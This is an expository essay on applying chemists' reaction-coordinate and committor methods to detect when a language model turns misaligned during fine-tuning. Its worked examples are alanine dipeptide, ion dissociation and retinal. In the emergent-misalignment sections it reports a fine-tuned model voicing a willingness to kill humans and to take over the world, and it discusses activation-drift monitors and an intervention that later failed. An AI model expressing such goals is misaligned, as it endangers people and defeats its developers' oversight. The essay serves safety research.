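# Reaction coordinates for the onset of unwanted behavior in model training

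## What would a reaction coordinate for a training run be?

A reaction coordinate is a variable that measures how far a system has moved from one stable state to another. Chemists use reaction coordinates to study molecules, whose atoms move constantly but only rarely rearrange into a new shape. A good coordinate reduces the positions of all those atoms to one or two numbers that are enough to predict whether a rearrangement under way will finish or reverse.

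Training a neural network is a bit like a chemical reaction. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, change a little at every step, partly at random, and sometimes the behavior changes qualitatively. A language model that used to answer questions sensibly may start to recommend dangerous acts or deceive its users. Researchers call such a model misaligned because it acts against what its developers and users want. If a few directions in the space of weights governed the change in behavior, the methods chemists developed to find reaction coordinates might locate them.

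### A molecule with two shapes

Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule that chemists use to test new methods. It has 22 atoms and around 63 degrees of freedom, the independent numbers that fix its configuration. Tsai, Kuo and Tiwary (2020), in *Learning molecular dynamics with simple language model*, simulated it at 450 kelvin and found two dominant shapes. The molecule stayed in the more common shape for about 5.7 nanoseconds on average before jumping to the other, and jumped back after about 0.1 nanoseconds, so it spent roughly 98% of the time in the more common shape. The jumps are quick. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, describe simulations that start midway between the shapes, in which one picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond) was long enough to see which way each simulation went.

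Both shapes are metastable states, meaning that the molecule stays in each for a long time before leaving. *Variational deep learning of equilibrium transition path ensembles* (Singh and Limmer, 2023) defines each state precisely as a set of configurations within which the molecule settles in much less time than $1/k$, where $k$ is the rate of jumps. Between those two timescales, the probability that a jump has happened grows in proportion to the time elapsed and no longer depends on how the molecule entered the state.

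People can't take in 63 numbers at once, so chemists work with collective variables, which are low-dimensional functions of the full configuration. For alanine dipeptide, they usually use two twist angles along the backbone, φ and ψ, which separate the two shapes well. Mori and colleagues define one shape by φ between −150° and 30° with ψ between 0° and 180°, and the other by φ between 30° and 130° with ψ between −180° and 0°. A variable that separates two states like this is called an order parameter.

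A map of how often the molecule visits each combination of φ and ψ has two valleys with a pass between them. In work that Mori and colleagues review, Bolhuis and colleagues took configurations near the pass and estimated the committor, which is the chance of reaching the second shape before the first, given fresh random velocities. The values spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, whereas they would have clustered around one half if every molecule at the pass were halfway through its change. Some molecules were nearly certain to go through and others nearly certain to fall back, and an observer could not tell which were which from φ and ψ alone. When Bolhuis and colleagues included another twist angle, θ, the values did cluster at one half.

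Let $\xi(x)$ be a collective variable and $p_B(x)$ the chance that a system starting from configuration $x$ reaches state B before state A.

- $\xi$ is an order parameter if $\xi(x) < a$ everywhere in A and $\xi(x) > b$ everywhere in B, for some thresholds $a < b$.
- $\xi$ is a reaction coordinate if $p_B(x) \approx f(\xi(x))$ for some function $f$ that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Mori and colleagues use $f(q) = [1 + \tanh(q)]/2$.

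An order parameter only has to differ between the two end states, so even a quantity that changes only after the jump is over qualifies. A reaction coordinate must also describe the states in between, where the outcome is still undecided.

The literature uses the term more loosely. *Effective Dynamics and Transition Pathways from Koopman-Inspired Neural Learning of Collective Variables* (2026) observes that many authors use "collective variable" and "reaction coordinate" interchangeably, sometimes to mean progress through one particular transition and sometimes to mean a global summary of a system with many transitions. The first sense is the relevant one for the onset of misalignment.

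### From atoms to weights

*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024) adapted statistical methods from physics to detect abrupt changes in language models automatically, partly because choosing order parameters by hand takes so much intuition. A reaction coordinate must also predict where the system goes next, so the search for one starts with the equations of motion.

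Singh and Limmer's molecule obeys

$$\gamma \dot{x} = -\nabla V(x) + \eta(t),$$

where $V$ is the energy, $\gamma$ is friction and $\eta$ stands for random kicks from heat. The simplest training rule takes a random batch of examples $\mathcal{D}_t$, computes the slope of the loss $L$ (the model's error) on that batch, and moves the weights $w$ a small step $\epsilon$ downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon \nabla L(w_t; \mathcal{D}_t) = w_t - \epsilon \nabla L(w_t) + \epsilon\, n_t.$$

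Here $\nabla L(w_t)$ is the slope averaged over all the data, and $n_t$ is the difference between the current batch's slope and that average. $n_t$ takes the place of the heat. Most modern optimisers also use running averages of past slopes to compute the next step, so the full state of a run includes these averages as well as the weights, just as the full state of a physical system includes velocities as well as positions.

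The two states need a measuring instrument. Someone picks an evaluation, for instance the share of a model's answers that a judge flags as harmful. They call the model acceptable when the score is below one threshold and misaligned when it is above another. The whole mapping then looks like this:

| Molecule | Training run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities | Weights and optimiser state | Definition |
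| Random kicks from heat | Random choice and order of data | Definition; that the noise acts like heat is an assumption |
| Two shapes | Evaluation score below or above a threshold | Definition |
| Long stays, rare jumps | The score holds steady for many steps, then moves | Assumption |
| Chance decides the outcome midway | Different data orders lead to different outcomes | Assumption |
| A few angles predict the outcome | A few directions predict the outcome | Assumption |

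The evaluation score is an order parameter by construction, because it defines the two states it separates. It could still be as poor a guide to the transition as φ and ψ were, and two checkpoints with the same low score might behave very differently after further training.

The assumptions can fail separately. Alanine dipeptide jumps back and forth for as long as the simulation lasts, whereas a training run goes through its schedule only once. If harmful data pushes the weights steadily in one direction, the model never settles in an acceptable state, and the number of steps taken is about as good a coordinate as any. If every data order ends in misalignment, the chance of ending up misaligned is 1 from the first step, and no variable could improve on that forecast. Even if chance matters, the outcome might depend on thousands of directions at once.

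### Two test cases

The best-studied onset of misalignment is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the resulting model expressed a willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world when asked unrelated questions, though neither appeared in the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-source models showed it consistently.

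In a typical evaluation, from *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the model answers eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) label a model dangerous once more than 6% of its usable answers score below 30. This threshold is blurry because, with 400 answers, a true rate of 6% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points even if the answers are independent. A model exactly at the threshold would therefore usually measure between 4% and 8%. "Misaligned" may also cover different things. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found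 that average harmlessness scores after such fine-tuning can range from 73 on some questions to 99 on others.

Chance may affect whether a model becomes misaligned, as the mapping requires. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model with two random seeds, and three models showed significant misalignment on only one seed. But for one of the three, Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure-code version scored worse than a control trained on secure code under both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale. Two seeds are too few to distinguish a transition that sometimes fails to happen from a single gradual effect measured with noise.

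Grokking is a cleaner, harmless case. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) describes it as delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples while doing little better than chance on unseen ones, and much later starts to get those right too. The usual task is modular addition, which maps two numbers $a$ and $b$ to the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a prime $p$. For $p = 97$, the full table has 9,409 entries. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a network can fit the training data perfectly either by memorising those entries or by learning the rule behind all of them, but only the rule works on the rest of the table. The delay depends on the task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), it was about 3.5 times as long for modular multiplication as for addition at $p = 97$, and a third task, sparse parity, showed no delay.

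Grokking does not resemble deception, but it has an advantage for finding a reaction coordinate. The evaluation can cover every unseen entry of the table, so the boundary between the states has no sampling error.

### How researchers train and observe the models

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$, which full fine-tuning would change, and trains a small addition to it, $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) gives a figure of 37.7 million trained numbers for the whole of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

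This makes the search for a coordinate easier, but it also builds in some of the simplicity that the search is supposed to discover. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), LoRA also shifts a model's outputs less than full fine-tuning does and is more sensitive to the learning rate. A direction found under LoRA therefore needs to be checked under full fine-tuning.

Researchers see a run only through its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on insecure code lasted 43 steps, with a checkpoint every 5, and Nghiem and colleagues took measurements every 10 steps. A transition that takes three steps could fall between two checkpoints. A checkpoint must also include the optimiser's state if researchers want to resume the run exactly.

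An activation direction describes what happens inside the model as it processes text. At each layer the model represents its input as a long list of numbers, its activations, and many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in that space. To find one for harmlessness, Nghiem and colleagues wrote five instructions telling the model to be safe and five telling it to drop all constraints, and paired each with 30 questions. This gave 150 activation vectors of each kind. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

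$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

They did the same for six other traits, including power-seeking and honesty. Then at every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction since the start.

### Directions in weights and directions in activations

An activation direction is different from a direction in weight space. A weight direction is a way of changing the model and exists even without a prompt, whereas an activation direction is a way the model's response to a particular input can vary. Training changes the weights, and the activations change as a result.

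Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both into one equation. If a layer turns its input $h$ into $Wh + b$, then changing the weights by $\Delta W$ and the constant term by $\Delta b$ shifts the output by

$$\Delta h = \Delta W\, h + \Delta b.$$

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, so it uses only $\Delta b$ and shifts the activations equally for every input. A LoRA update uses only $\Delta W$, so its shift depends on the input. A rank-one LoRA update is nearly the same as steering, because $\Delta W = u v^{\top}$ for some vectors $u$ and $v$, and the shift $(v \cdot h)\,u$ is always along $u$, though the amount varies with the input. At higher ranks, the activations for different inputs can shift in different directions.

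That holds for a single layer. For changes that pass through many layers, *First-Order Steering* (2026) calculates how each layer's activations respond to a slight change in the strength of a weight update. This turns the update into activation directions, but only to first order, and the approximation worsens when the response is strongly nonlinear.

With the prompts held fixed, the average activation along a direction is a function of the weights, so it is a valid collective variable for training. But many different settings of the weights give the same average, and they may respond differently to the next batch of data. The same difficulty arises with molecules. *Effective Dynamics and Transition Pathways* points out that the motion of a collective variable generally depends on the full state as well as on the variable's own value.

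### What a successful coordinate would give

The most immediate use of a reaction coordinate would be earlier warning. Behavioral tests detect misalignment only once the model gives bad answers, and they require many generated answers per checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor on activation drift. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm at or before the point where measured behavior crossed the 6% line, which is encouraging, though that count includes ties. But they fitted the monitor to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, which makes it a low-compute order parameter. To count as a reaction coordinate, it would have to identify which of the checkpoints that now behave equally well will later become misaligned. Some candidates may not even track current misalignment. Rao and colleagues found that abrupt turns in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had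 treated as a signature of emergent misalignment, did not consistently accompany misaligned behavior.

A coordinate might also offer a place to intervene. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes in selected internal features during fine-tuning. The constraint worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually came back with further training. Those features may have been one of several routes to misalignment. Although a correlate of misalignment can be good enough for a warning, an intervention has to act on a variable that the transition depends on.

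An explanation is the third thing to hope for, and probably the hardest to get. θ was informative because a chemist can point to the bond that twists. A combination of millions of weights could predict the outcome of training perfectly without anyone being able to interpret it. Even for a molecule of 22 atoms, Mori and colleagues needed separate attribution methods to find that the predictions of their neural network, trained on 90 candidate variables, depended mainly on φ and θ.

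## How do chemists find a reaction coordinate and check it?

Chemists judge a candidate coordinate by comparing it with the committor, the chance $p_B(x)$ of reaching state B before state A, which many papers write as $q(x)$. In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, Weare and Dinner (2026) call it arguably the optimal reaction coordinate. But it depends on the position of every atom, and nobody can write it down for a real molecule. Chemists therefore spend most of their effort estimating it from simulations and then looking for a few variables that reproduce it.

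### An equation for the committor

The mathematics is simplest for overdamped motion, in which friction is so strong that a molecule's velocity has no lasting effect. In units that set the friction to one, as in *A Finite Expression Method for Solving High-Dimensional Committor Problems* (2023), the motion is

$$dx = -\nabla U(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2kT}\,dW,$$

where $U$ is the energy, $T$ the temperature, $k$ Boltzmann's constant and $dW$ a random kick. The product $kT$ is the typical energy of thermal motion, and chemists often give barrier heights as multiples of it.

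Now let the molecule move for an instant. Its chance of reaching B first is the average of the chances at all the places where it might land, so $q(x)$ must equal the average of $q(x+dx)$. In that average, the downhill pull changes $q$ at the rate $-\nabla U\cdot\nabla q$ and the kicks change it at the rate $kT\,\nabla^2 q$. The two have to cancel:

$$kT\,\nabla^2 q - \nabla U\cdot\nabla q = 0 \ \text{ outside A and B}, \qquad q = 0 \text{ in A}, \quad q = 1 \text{ in B}.$$

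This is the backward Kolmogorov equation. It has an explicit solution only in special cases, and one dimension is such a case. There it reads $kT\,q'' = U'q'$, so $q'$ is proportional to $e^{U/kT}$. If A ends at $a$ and B begins at $b$, then

$$q(x) = \frac{\int_a^x e^{U(y)/kT}\,dy}{\int_a^b e^{U(y)/kT}\,dy}.$$

The integrand is largest where the energy is highest, so $q$ does most of its rising near the top of the barrier.

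The double well $U = h(x^2-1)^2$ has valleys at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ and a barrier of height $h$ between them. Suppose A is everything left of $-1$, B is everything right of $1$, and $h = 5kT$. By symmetry, $q(0) = 0.5$. The integral of $e^{U/kT}$ is about 26.2 from 0 to 0.2 and about 43.7 from 0 to 1, so $q(0.2) = 0.5 + 26.2/(2\times 43.7) \approx 0.80$.

| $x$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
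| $q(x)$ | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At $x = 0.2$ the molecule has come down by only $0.4kT$, yet it already has an 80% chance of finishing the transition.

The committor changes more sharply when the barrier is higher. *An Introduction To Langer's Theory* (2022) shows that it follows an error function close to the top of the barrier. For this well, the formula is $q \approx \tfrac12[1+\operatorname{erf}(x\sqrt{2h/kT})]$. With $h = 5kT$, $q$ rises from 0.02 to 0.98 between about $x=-0.53$ and $x=0.53$. With $h = 40kT$, the same rise occurs between $x=-0.16$ and $x=0.16$, and the outcome is nearly certain everywhere else.

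The equation above holds only in the limit of high friction. When friction is weaker, the committor depends on velocity as well as position, because a molecule at the top of the barrier that is already moving right will probably end up on the right. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) treats this case.

### Counting outcomes

For a real molecule, chemists can measure $q(x)$ directly by shooting. They start $M$ simulations from $x$ with fresh random velocities and find the fraction that reach B first. Each simulation is like a coin toss, so the standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/M}$, which is 0.05 for 100 simulations and $q = 0.5$.

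Small probabilities take many more simulations to estimate. Breebaart, Lazzeri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish*, point out that a reliable estimate of $q \approx 10^{-3}$ takes thousands of simulations for a single configuration. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 100,000 simulations.

Shooting also needs starting configurations. The informative ones lie between the two states, where the molecule spends almost no time, so an ordinary simulation contains hardly any of them.

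### Transition path sampling

Transition path sampling collects such configurations by making new successful paths out of old ones. Falkner, Coretti and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*, give the rules for the standard version:

1. Start with one path that leads from A to B. It can be quite unrealistic. Breebaart and colleagues started one of their searches from a straight line.
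2. Pick a point on the path at random, with every point equally likely.
3. Keep the positions of the atoms at that point but draw new random velocities.
4. Simulate forward from there, and also backward in time, until each half enters A or B.
5. If the new path doesn't run from A to B, reject it. If it does, accept it with probability $\min[1, L_{\text{old}}/L_{\text{new}}]$, where $L$ is the number of points on a path.
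6. After a rejection, count the old path once more. Then return to step 2 with whichever path is current.

The ratio of lengths is needed because any particular point is less likely to be picked on a longer path. After enough rounds the starting path no longer matters, and the collection matches the successful paths that an extremely long simulation would produce. No artificial force pushes the molecule over the barrier, and the chemist has to supply only the first path and the definitions of A and B in advance.

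The acceptance rule is easy to get wrong. Two popular variants, aimless shooting and spring shooting, pick each new point close to the last one to keep the search near the barrier. Falkner and colleagues tested the published versions for paths of variable length on a one-dimensional double well with a barrier of about $5kT$. Both produced the wrong mix of paths. The corrected versions gave the right mix but were much slower. The errors shrink at higher barriers, and Falkner and colleagues think many earlier qualitative conclusions will still hold.

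Many attempts fail even when the method is working correctly. In the overdamped case, the two halves of a path end in different states with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most one half. *Data-driven path collective variables* (2023) set the step between starting points so that about 35% of attempts succeeded. It ran 100 separate searches of 2,200 attempts each and kept 1,000 well-spaced configurations from the total of 220,000.

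### The committor test

To test a candidate variable, a chemist collects many configurations with the variable fixed at its supposed halfway value. They run a batch of simulations from each configuration, record the fraction that reach B, and plot a histogram of these fractions. If the coordinate is good, every configuration has $q$ near 0.5, so the histogram has a single peak there. With 100 simulations per configuration, sampling error alone gives that peak a standard deviation of 0.05. Peaks at 0 and 1 refute the candidate, because most of the configurations were already committed to one side or the other.

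A variable that looks sensible can still fail as a reaction coordinate. Near a pass between two valleys, the outcome depends on position along a single direction, and the committor along it is again a ratio of integrals. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) derives this even for forces that don't come from an energy. In two dimensions, suppose the energy falls along a direction $u$ and rises equally steeply along the perpendicular direction $v$, so that $U = \tfrac12 a(v^2-u^2)$. The committor is then $\Phi(u\sqrt{a/kT})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

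Suppose a chemist tracks $x$, which points at an angle $\alpha$ away from $u$. As long as $\alpha$ is below 45°, a histogram of $x$ has its minimum at $x=0$, as expected at a barrier. But the configurations with $x=0$ lie along a line that crosses the true dividing line $u=0$. Their committor values are distributed as $\Phi(sZ)$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $s^2 = \sin^2\alpha/\cos 2\alpha$.

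| Angle between $x$ and $u$ | $s$ | Configurations with $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75 | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 100% | Spike at 0.5 |
| 20° | 0.39 | 92% | Broad peak at 0.5 |
| 35.3° | 1 | 50% | Flat |
| 41.8° | 2 | 26% | Peaks at 0 and 1 |

Bolhuis and colleagues found the flat histogram for the angles φ and ψ in alanine dipeptide. The test is also fairly loose, so a variable whose direction is off by 20° would probably pass.

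The distance between a sodium ion and a chloride ion is the obvious coordinate for their separation in water, but it leaves out the surrounding water, on which the outcome depends. *Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation and interpretable analysis* (Okada, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Geissler and colleagues held this distance at its value at the top of the barrier. The committor values formed two peaks, with most configurations near 0 or near 1. The sodium ion mostly had five close neighbours when the ions were about to rejoin and six when they were about to separate.

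Okada and colleagues repeated the measurement with one ion pair and 2,048 water molecules. They ran 100 one-picosecond simulations from each of 7,600 configurations, and the values again clustered near 0 and 1. This is a less clean test because they included distances from 3.2 to 4.3 ångströms, which extend to the edges of both states, so even a perfect coordinate would have produced some values near 0 and 1.

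### Fitting the committor with neural networks

A failed test doesn't suggest a better variable, and for a long time chemists found replacements mostly by intuition and trial and error. They can now fit a neural network to the outcomes of shooting. If $r_{A,i}$ simulations from configuration $x_i$ reached A and $r_{B,i}$ reached B, they adjust the network to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, r_{B,i}\ln q(x_i) + r_{A,i}\ln(1-q(x_i)) \,\big].$$

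Because the network pools evidence from similar configurations, two simulations per configuration can be enough.

When the barrier is high, though, a network can score well just by predicting which side of it a configuration is on. Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, where they studied rotation around a double bond in retinal, the molecule that absorbs light in the eye. The rotation has a barrier of about 100 kilojoules per mole, or $40kT$ at 300 kelvin. They had the network output the logit, $\ell = \ln[q/(1-q)]$, instead of $q$. On the logit scale, 0.001 and 0.01 are about as far apart as 0.01 and 0.1, so differences far from $q = 0.5$ still count.

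They generated 32,727 paths, of which about 3,000 (9.1%) were complete transitions. To check the network, they ran 400 simulations from each of more than 400 other structures. The network's predictions agreed well with the simulation counts for $q$ between 0.02 and 0.98. For another 145 structures, the network predicted values near 0.5. The measured values averaged 0.506, and their distribution had a single peak.

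Töpfer and colleagues then looked for the inputs that mattered by replacing one input at a time with random numbers and measuring how much the fit worsened. Out of 528 inputs, only four made a noticeable difference, all of them twist angles around the double bond. Finally, they searched for short formulas that could replace the network. A formula with two of the angles was

$$\ell \approx -5.76\,(\cos\theta_1 + \cos\theta_2).$$

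A more complicated formula with all four angles fitted only 8% better, but the difference was important. Both formulas put the halfway surface in the right place, but the two-angle formula implies that $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ turn together. In the simulated transitions, $\theta_1$ mostly turns first, then $\theta_2$ near the halfway point, then $\theta_1$ again. A coordinate can therefore be accurate at $q=0.5$ but wrong before it, where accuracy matters for early warning of misalignment.

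The easiest route on a map of the free energy is a straight line, with both angles turning together, so the map would not have revealed the staggered motion either. According to Töpfer and colleagues, the motion is staggered because a crossing takes only about 0.13 picoseconds, too short for the energy to spread through the molecule, and because $\theta_2$ involves a light hydrogen atom that can move faster than the heavier atoms that define $\theta_1$.

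### Which inputs matter

Other groups use attribution methods from machine learning. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's output around one configuration. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, assigning each input the average change in the prediction when it is added to different subsets of the others.

Mori and colleagues applied both to alanine dipeptide, using 2,000 configurations with 100 simulations each. φ contributed most near the two end states, and θ contributed most around $q = 0.5$. A weighted sum of the 90 candidate variables also passed the committor test, so one fixed direction in the space of candidates was enough for this molecule. However, the weighted sum could not show the change from φ to θ, because its weights are the same everywhere.

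The results for salt were less clear. Okada and colleagues gave their network 1,296 descriptions of the surrounding water, and SHAP attributed the largest share of the prediction to oxygen atoms around the sodium ion, which agrees with Geissler and colleagues' finding. But the network's typical error was 0.128, well above the 0.05 that counting error could explain, so either the inputs or the fit probably missed something.

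Studies also disagree about how far from the ions the relevant water extends. When Ballard and Dellago fixed the water as well as the ion distance, the histogram became steadily sharper around 0.5 as they extended the fixed region to the third layer of molecules around the ions. SHAP gave little weight to anything beyond the first layer. Okada and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the first layer already reflects the state of the outer layers. If so, a low SHAP score doesn't show that a variable is irrelevant, because a network can get the same information from a correlated input.

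### Good sampling needs a good coordinate

All of these methods face a circular problem. To fit the committor, chemists need configurations whose outcome is still undecided, but to find those efficiently they need a good coordinate. Weare and Dinner suggest starting with a rough coordinate, which can be any variable that separates A from B (an order parameter), and using the results to guide the next round of sampling.

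Breebaart and colleagues turned this into a loop. They fit a rough committor to a short run of transition path sampling and use it to place a series of surfaces between A and B, each with a constant predicted $q$. For each surface, they sample paths that leave A and cross it, and measure the share that go on to cross the next one. They do the same from B in the other direction. Multiplying the shares in one direction gives the probability of getting all the way across. If there are six stages and one path in ten completes each, the total probability is one in a million, but each measured share is only one in ten. They use these probabilities to weight all the sampled paths, then refit the network and place new surfaces.

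They tested the loop on an artificial system with 22 dimensions, a barrier of $10kT$ and two routes across it. Only two of the dimensions affected the outcome, and the correct committor was known from theory. The first fit, from 1,000 shots, was accurate near the barrier but poor near the end states. After two rounds, the network matched the theory out to $\ell = 12$, which corresponds to probabilities of a few in a million. It also gave the 20 irrelevant dimensions almost no weight.

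Their second system was a small molecule leaving a ring-shaped host in water, which they estimate happens about once in eight years. They reduced 14 variables to seven and reported committor values down to about $10^{-15}$. No exact answer exists for this system, so the evidence is indirect. The binding strength they derived agreed reasonably well with an earlier calculation but was higher than in experiments, probably because of errors in the simulated forces.

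Iteration can miss a route. If the sampling finds only one of two routes, the network will learn to describe that route well but learn nothing about the other. The same problem would arise in a model with several routes into misalignment.

Weare and Dinner favour methods that don't need complete transitions. These methods use the averaging rule behind the Kolmogorov equation. Under this rule, the committor at the start of a short simulation must equal its average at the end, provided the simulation stops if it reaches A or B. A network can be fitted to satisfy the rule across many short simulations. Jeong and colleagues, whose work the review describes, used 5-nanosecond simulations to study two insulin molecules separating, and found four routes by which this happens. The simulations totalled 94 microseconds, less than a thousandth of the roughly 100 milliseconds the process takes.

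Short-piece methods can need much less computation than shooting. The computation shooting needs to reach a given relative accuracy far from B grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. Cheng and Weare proved that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, the computation needed for one short-piece method grows no faster than the cube of the height.

Such estimates can also reveal states that a standard measurement misses. Guo and colleagues studied a voltage-sensitive protein using 415 microseconds of simulation. They found five states along the committor, compared with two when the protein is judged by the electric charge it moves, which is what experimenters measure. Similarly, a single evaluation score could hide intermediate stages of training.

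Contreras Arredondo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *From Atoms to Dynamics*, tried to avoid choosing variables by giving their network the atomic coordinates directly. They used the same network design for alanine dipeptide, for a slightly longer peptide, for a reaction that forms a ring of carbon atoms, and for the folding of Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids. For the first three, the transition rates they derived were between 1.5 and 4.3 times the published values. For Trp-cage, the rate was within the range of earlier estimates.

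The network was most sensitive to the atoms one would expect. In the ring-forming reaction, these included the four atoms that form the new bonds. For alanine dipeptide, they were the atoms that define φ, followed by those that define ψ. But each atom belongs to several angles, so a ranking of atoms can't show whether ψ or θ is the better second variable. The circularity also remains. Contreras Arredondo and colleagues note that their results depend somewhat on the variables they used to push the smaller systems over their barriers when generating the data.

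### What the methods require

These tools work for molecules because molecular simulations meet some demanding conditions.

- Someone must define the end states. The definitions affect the results: one 208-microsecond simulation of Trp-cage contains anywhere from 12 to 31 folding and unfolding events, depending on where researchers draw the boundaries. Methods that look for slow variables avoid this step.
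- The dynamics must be restartable from any configuration with fresh randomness. For a training run, this means resuming from a checkpoint with a new data order.
- Standard transition path sampling also runs simulations backward, which is legitimate for a molecule in equilibrium. Training has no such symmetry. Forward shooting still works without it, and so do some of the short-piece methods, but methods that rely on reversibility do not.
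- The chosen variables must contain enough information to predict what happens next. If they leave out something slow, the system's history matters as well as its current state. Weare and Dinner suggest changing the length of the short pieces as a check, since the estimated committor should stay the same.
- There must be many transitions, or at least many attempts. Töpfer and colleagues had about 3,000 complete transitions. Mori and colleagues ran 200,000 simulations for a molecule of 22 atoms, and Okada and colleagues ran 760,000 for a pair of ions.

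Mori's and Okada's simulations each covered one picosecond. For a language model, the equivalent of one simulation is a separate continuation of training. Schreiber and Goldstein had two seeds per open model.

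## Can slow variables be read off a training trajectory?

A slow variable is a function of a system's state that keeps its value for a long time while the system's other variables fluctuate. In a molecule with two metastable shapes, the shape is usually the slowest thing to change, so a search for slow variables can find the transition without anyone defining the end states first. The search also needs only a recorded trajectory, with no restarts. This makes it attractive for studying training, where researchers often have little more than saved checkpoints.

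When one transition is much slower than everything else, the slowest variable is almost a reaction coordinate. Call this variable $\psi$, and suppose that it has nearly constant values $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ inside the two states. A molecule that starts at $x$, somewhere in between, soon falls into B with probability $q(x)$ or into A otherwise. The average of $\psi$ hardly changes in that short time, so

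$$\psi(x) \approx (1-q(x))\,\psi_A + q(x)\,\psi_B.$$

$\psi$ is then the committor, up to a shift and a change of scale. But if several slow processes happen at once, the slowest may be unrelated to the transition of interest.

### Variance and memory

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Let $x_t$ be the state at step $t$ minus its average over the run, and let $\langle\cdot\rangle$ denote an average over the run. The first component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises the variance $v^\top C(0)\,v$, where $C(0) = \langle x_t x_t^\top \rangle$ is the covariance matrix. The components are the eigenvectors of $C(0)$. PCA ignores the order of the checkpoints, so shuffling them would not change the components.

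Time-lagged independent component analysis (tICA) does use the order. It compares states that are $\tau$ steps apart, through $C(\tau) = \langle x_t x_{t+\tau}^\top \rangle$, and maximises the correlation between a variable's value now and its value $\tau$ steps later:

$$\frac{v^\top C(\tau)\,v}{v^\top C(0)\,v}.$$

The maximum solves the generalised eigenvalue problem

$$C(\tau)\,v = \lambda\, C(0)\,v,$$

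and $\lambda$ is the correlation itself. In equilibrium, the correlation of a slow process decays as $\lambda = e^{-\tau/t}$, which gives the implied timescale $t = -\tau/\ln\lambda$.

For example, take two independent variables, a fast one with variance 4 and lag correlation 0.1, and a slow one with variance 1 and lag correlation 0.9. Then $C(0)$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and $C(\tau)$ has 0.4 and 0.9.

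| Variable | Share of variance | $\lambda$ | Implied timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 0.1 | $0.43\tau$ |
| Slow | 20% | 0.9 | $9.5\tau$ |

PCA picks the fast variable and tICA picks the slow one. PCA's choice also depends on units. If the slow variable were measured in units a third as large, its variance would rise to 9 and PCA would pick it instead. tICA's choice would stay the same because the scale cancels in its ratio.

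Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, derived tICA from the principle that, for molecules in equilibrium, no trial variable has a longer true timescale than the slowest real process. Maximising a trial variable's timescale therefore brings it closer to that process. One of their test cases was KID, a disordered peptide of 30 amino acids whose largest motions are not its slowest.

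### Koopman operators and Markov state models

tICA considers only weighted sums of the variables that someone gives it. More general methods use the Koopman operator, which turns any function $g$ of the state into its expected value $\tau$ steps later:

$$\mathcal{K}_\tau g(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(x_{t+\tau}) \mid x_t = x\,].$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so this operator is linear even when the motion is not. It therefore has eigenfunctions, just as a matrix has eigenvectors. A function with $\mathcal{K}_\tau g = \lambda g$ is multiplied on average by $\lambda$ every $\tau$ steps, and the slow variables are those with $\lambda$ close to 1. The averaging rule for the committor is the case $\lambda = 1$, provided the motion stops when it reaches A or B.

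The simplest way to estimate the operator is regression, in which a researcher picks some functions and fits the matrix that best predicts their later values from their current ones. But Wu and Noé (2017), in *Variational approach for learning Markov processes from time series data*, point out that researchers cannot use the prediction error to choose the functions, since a constant function always has zero error.

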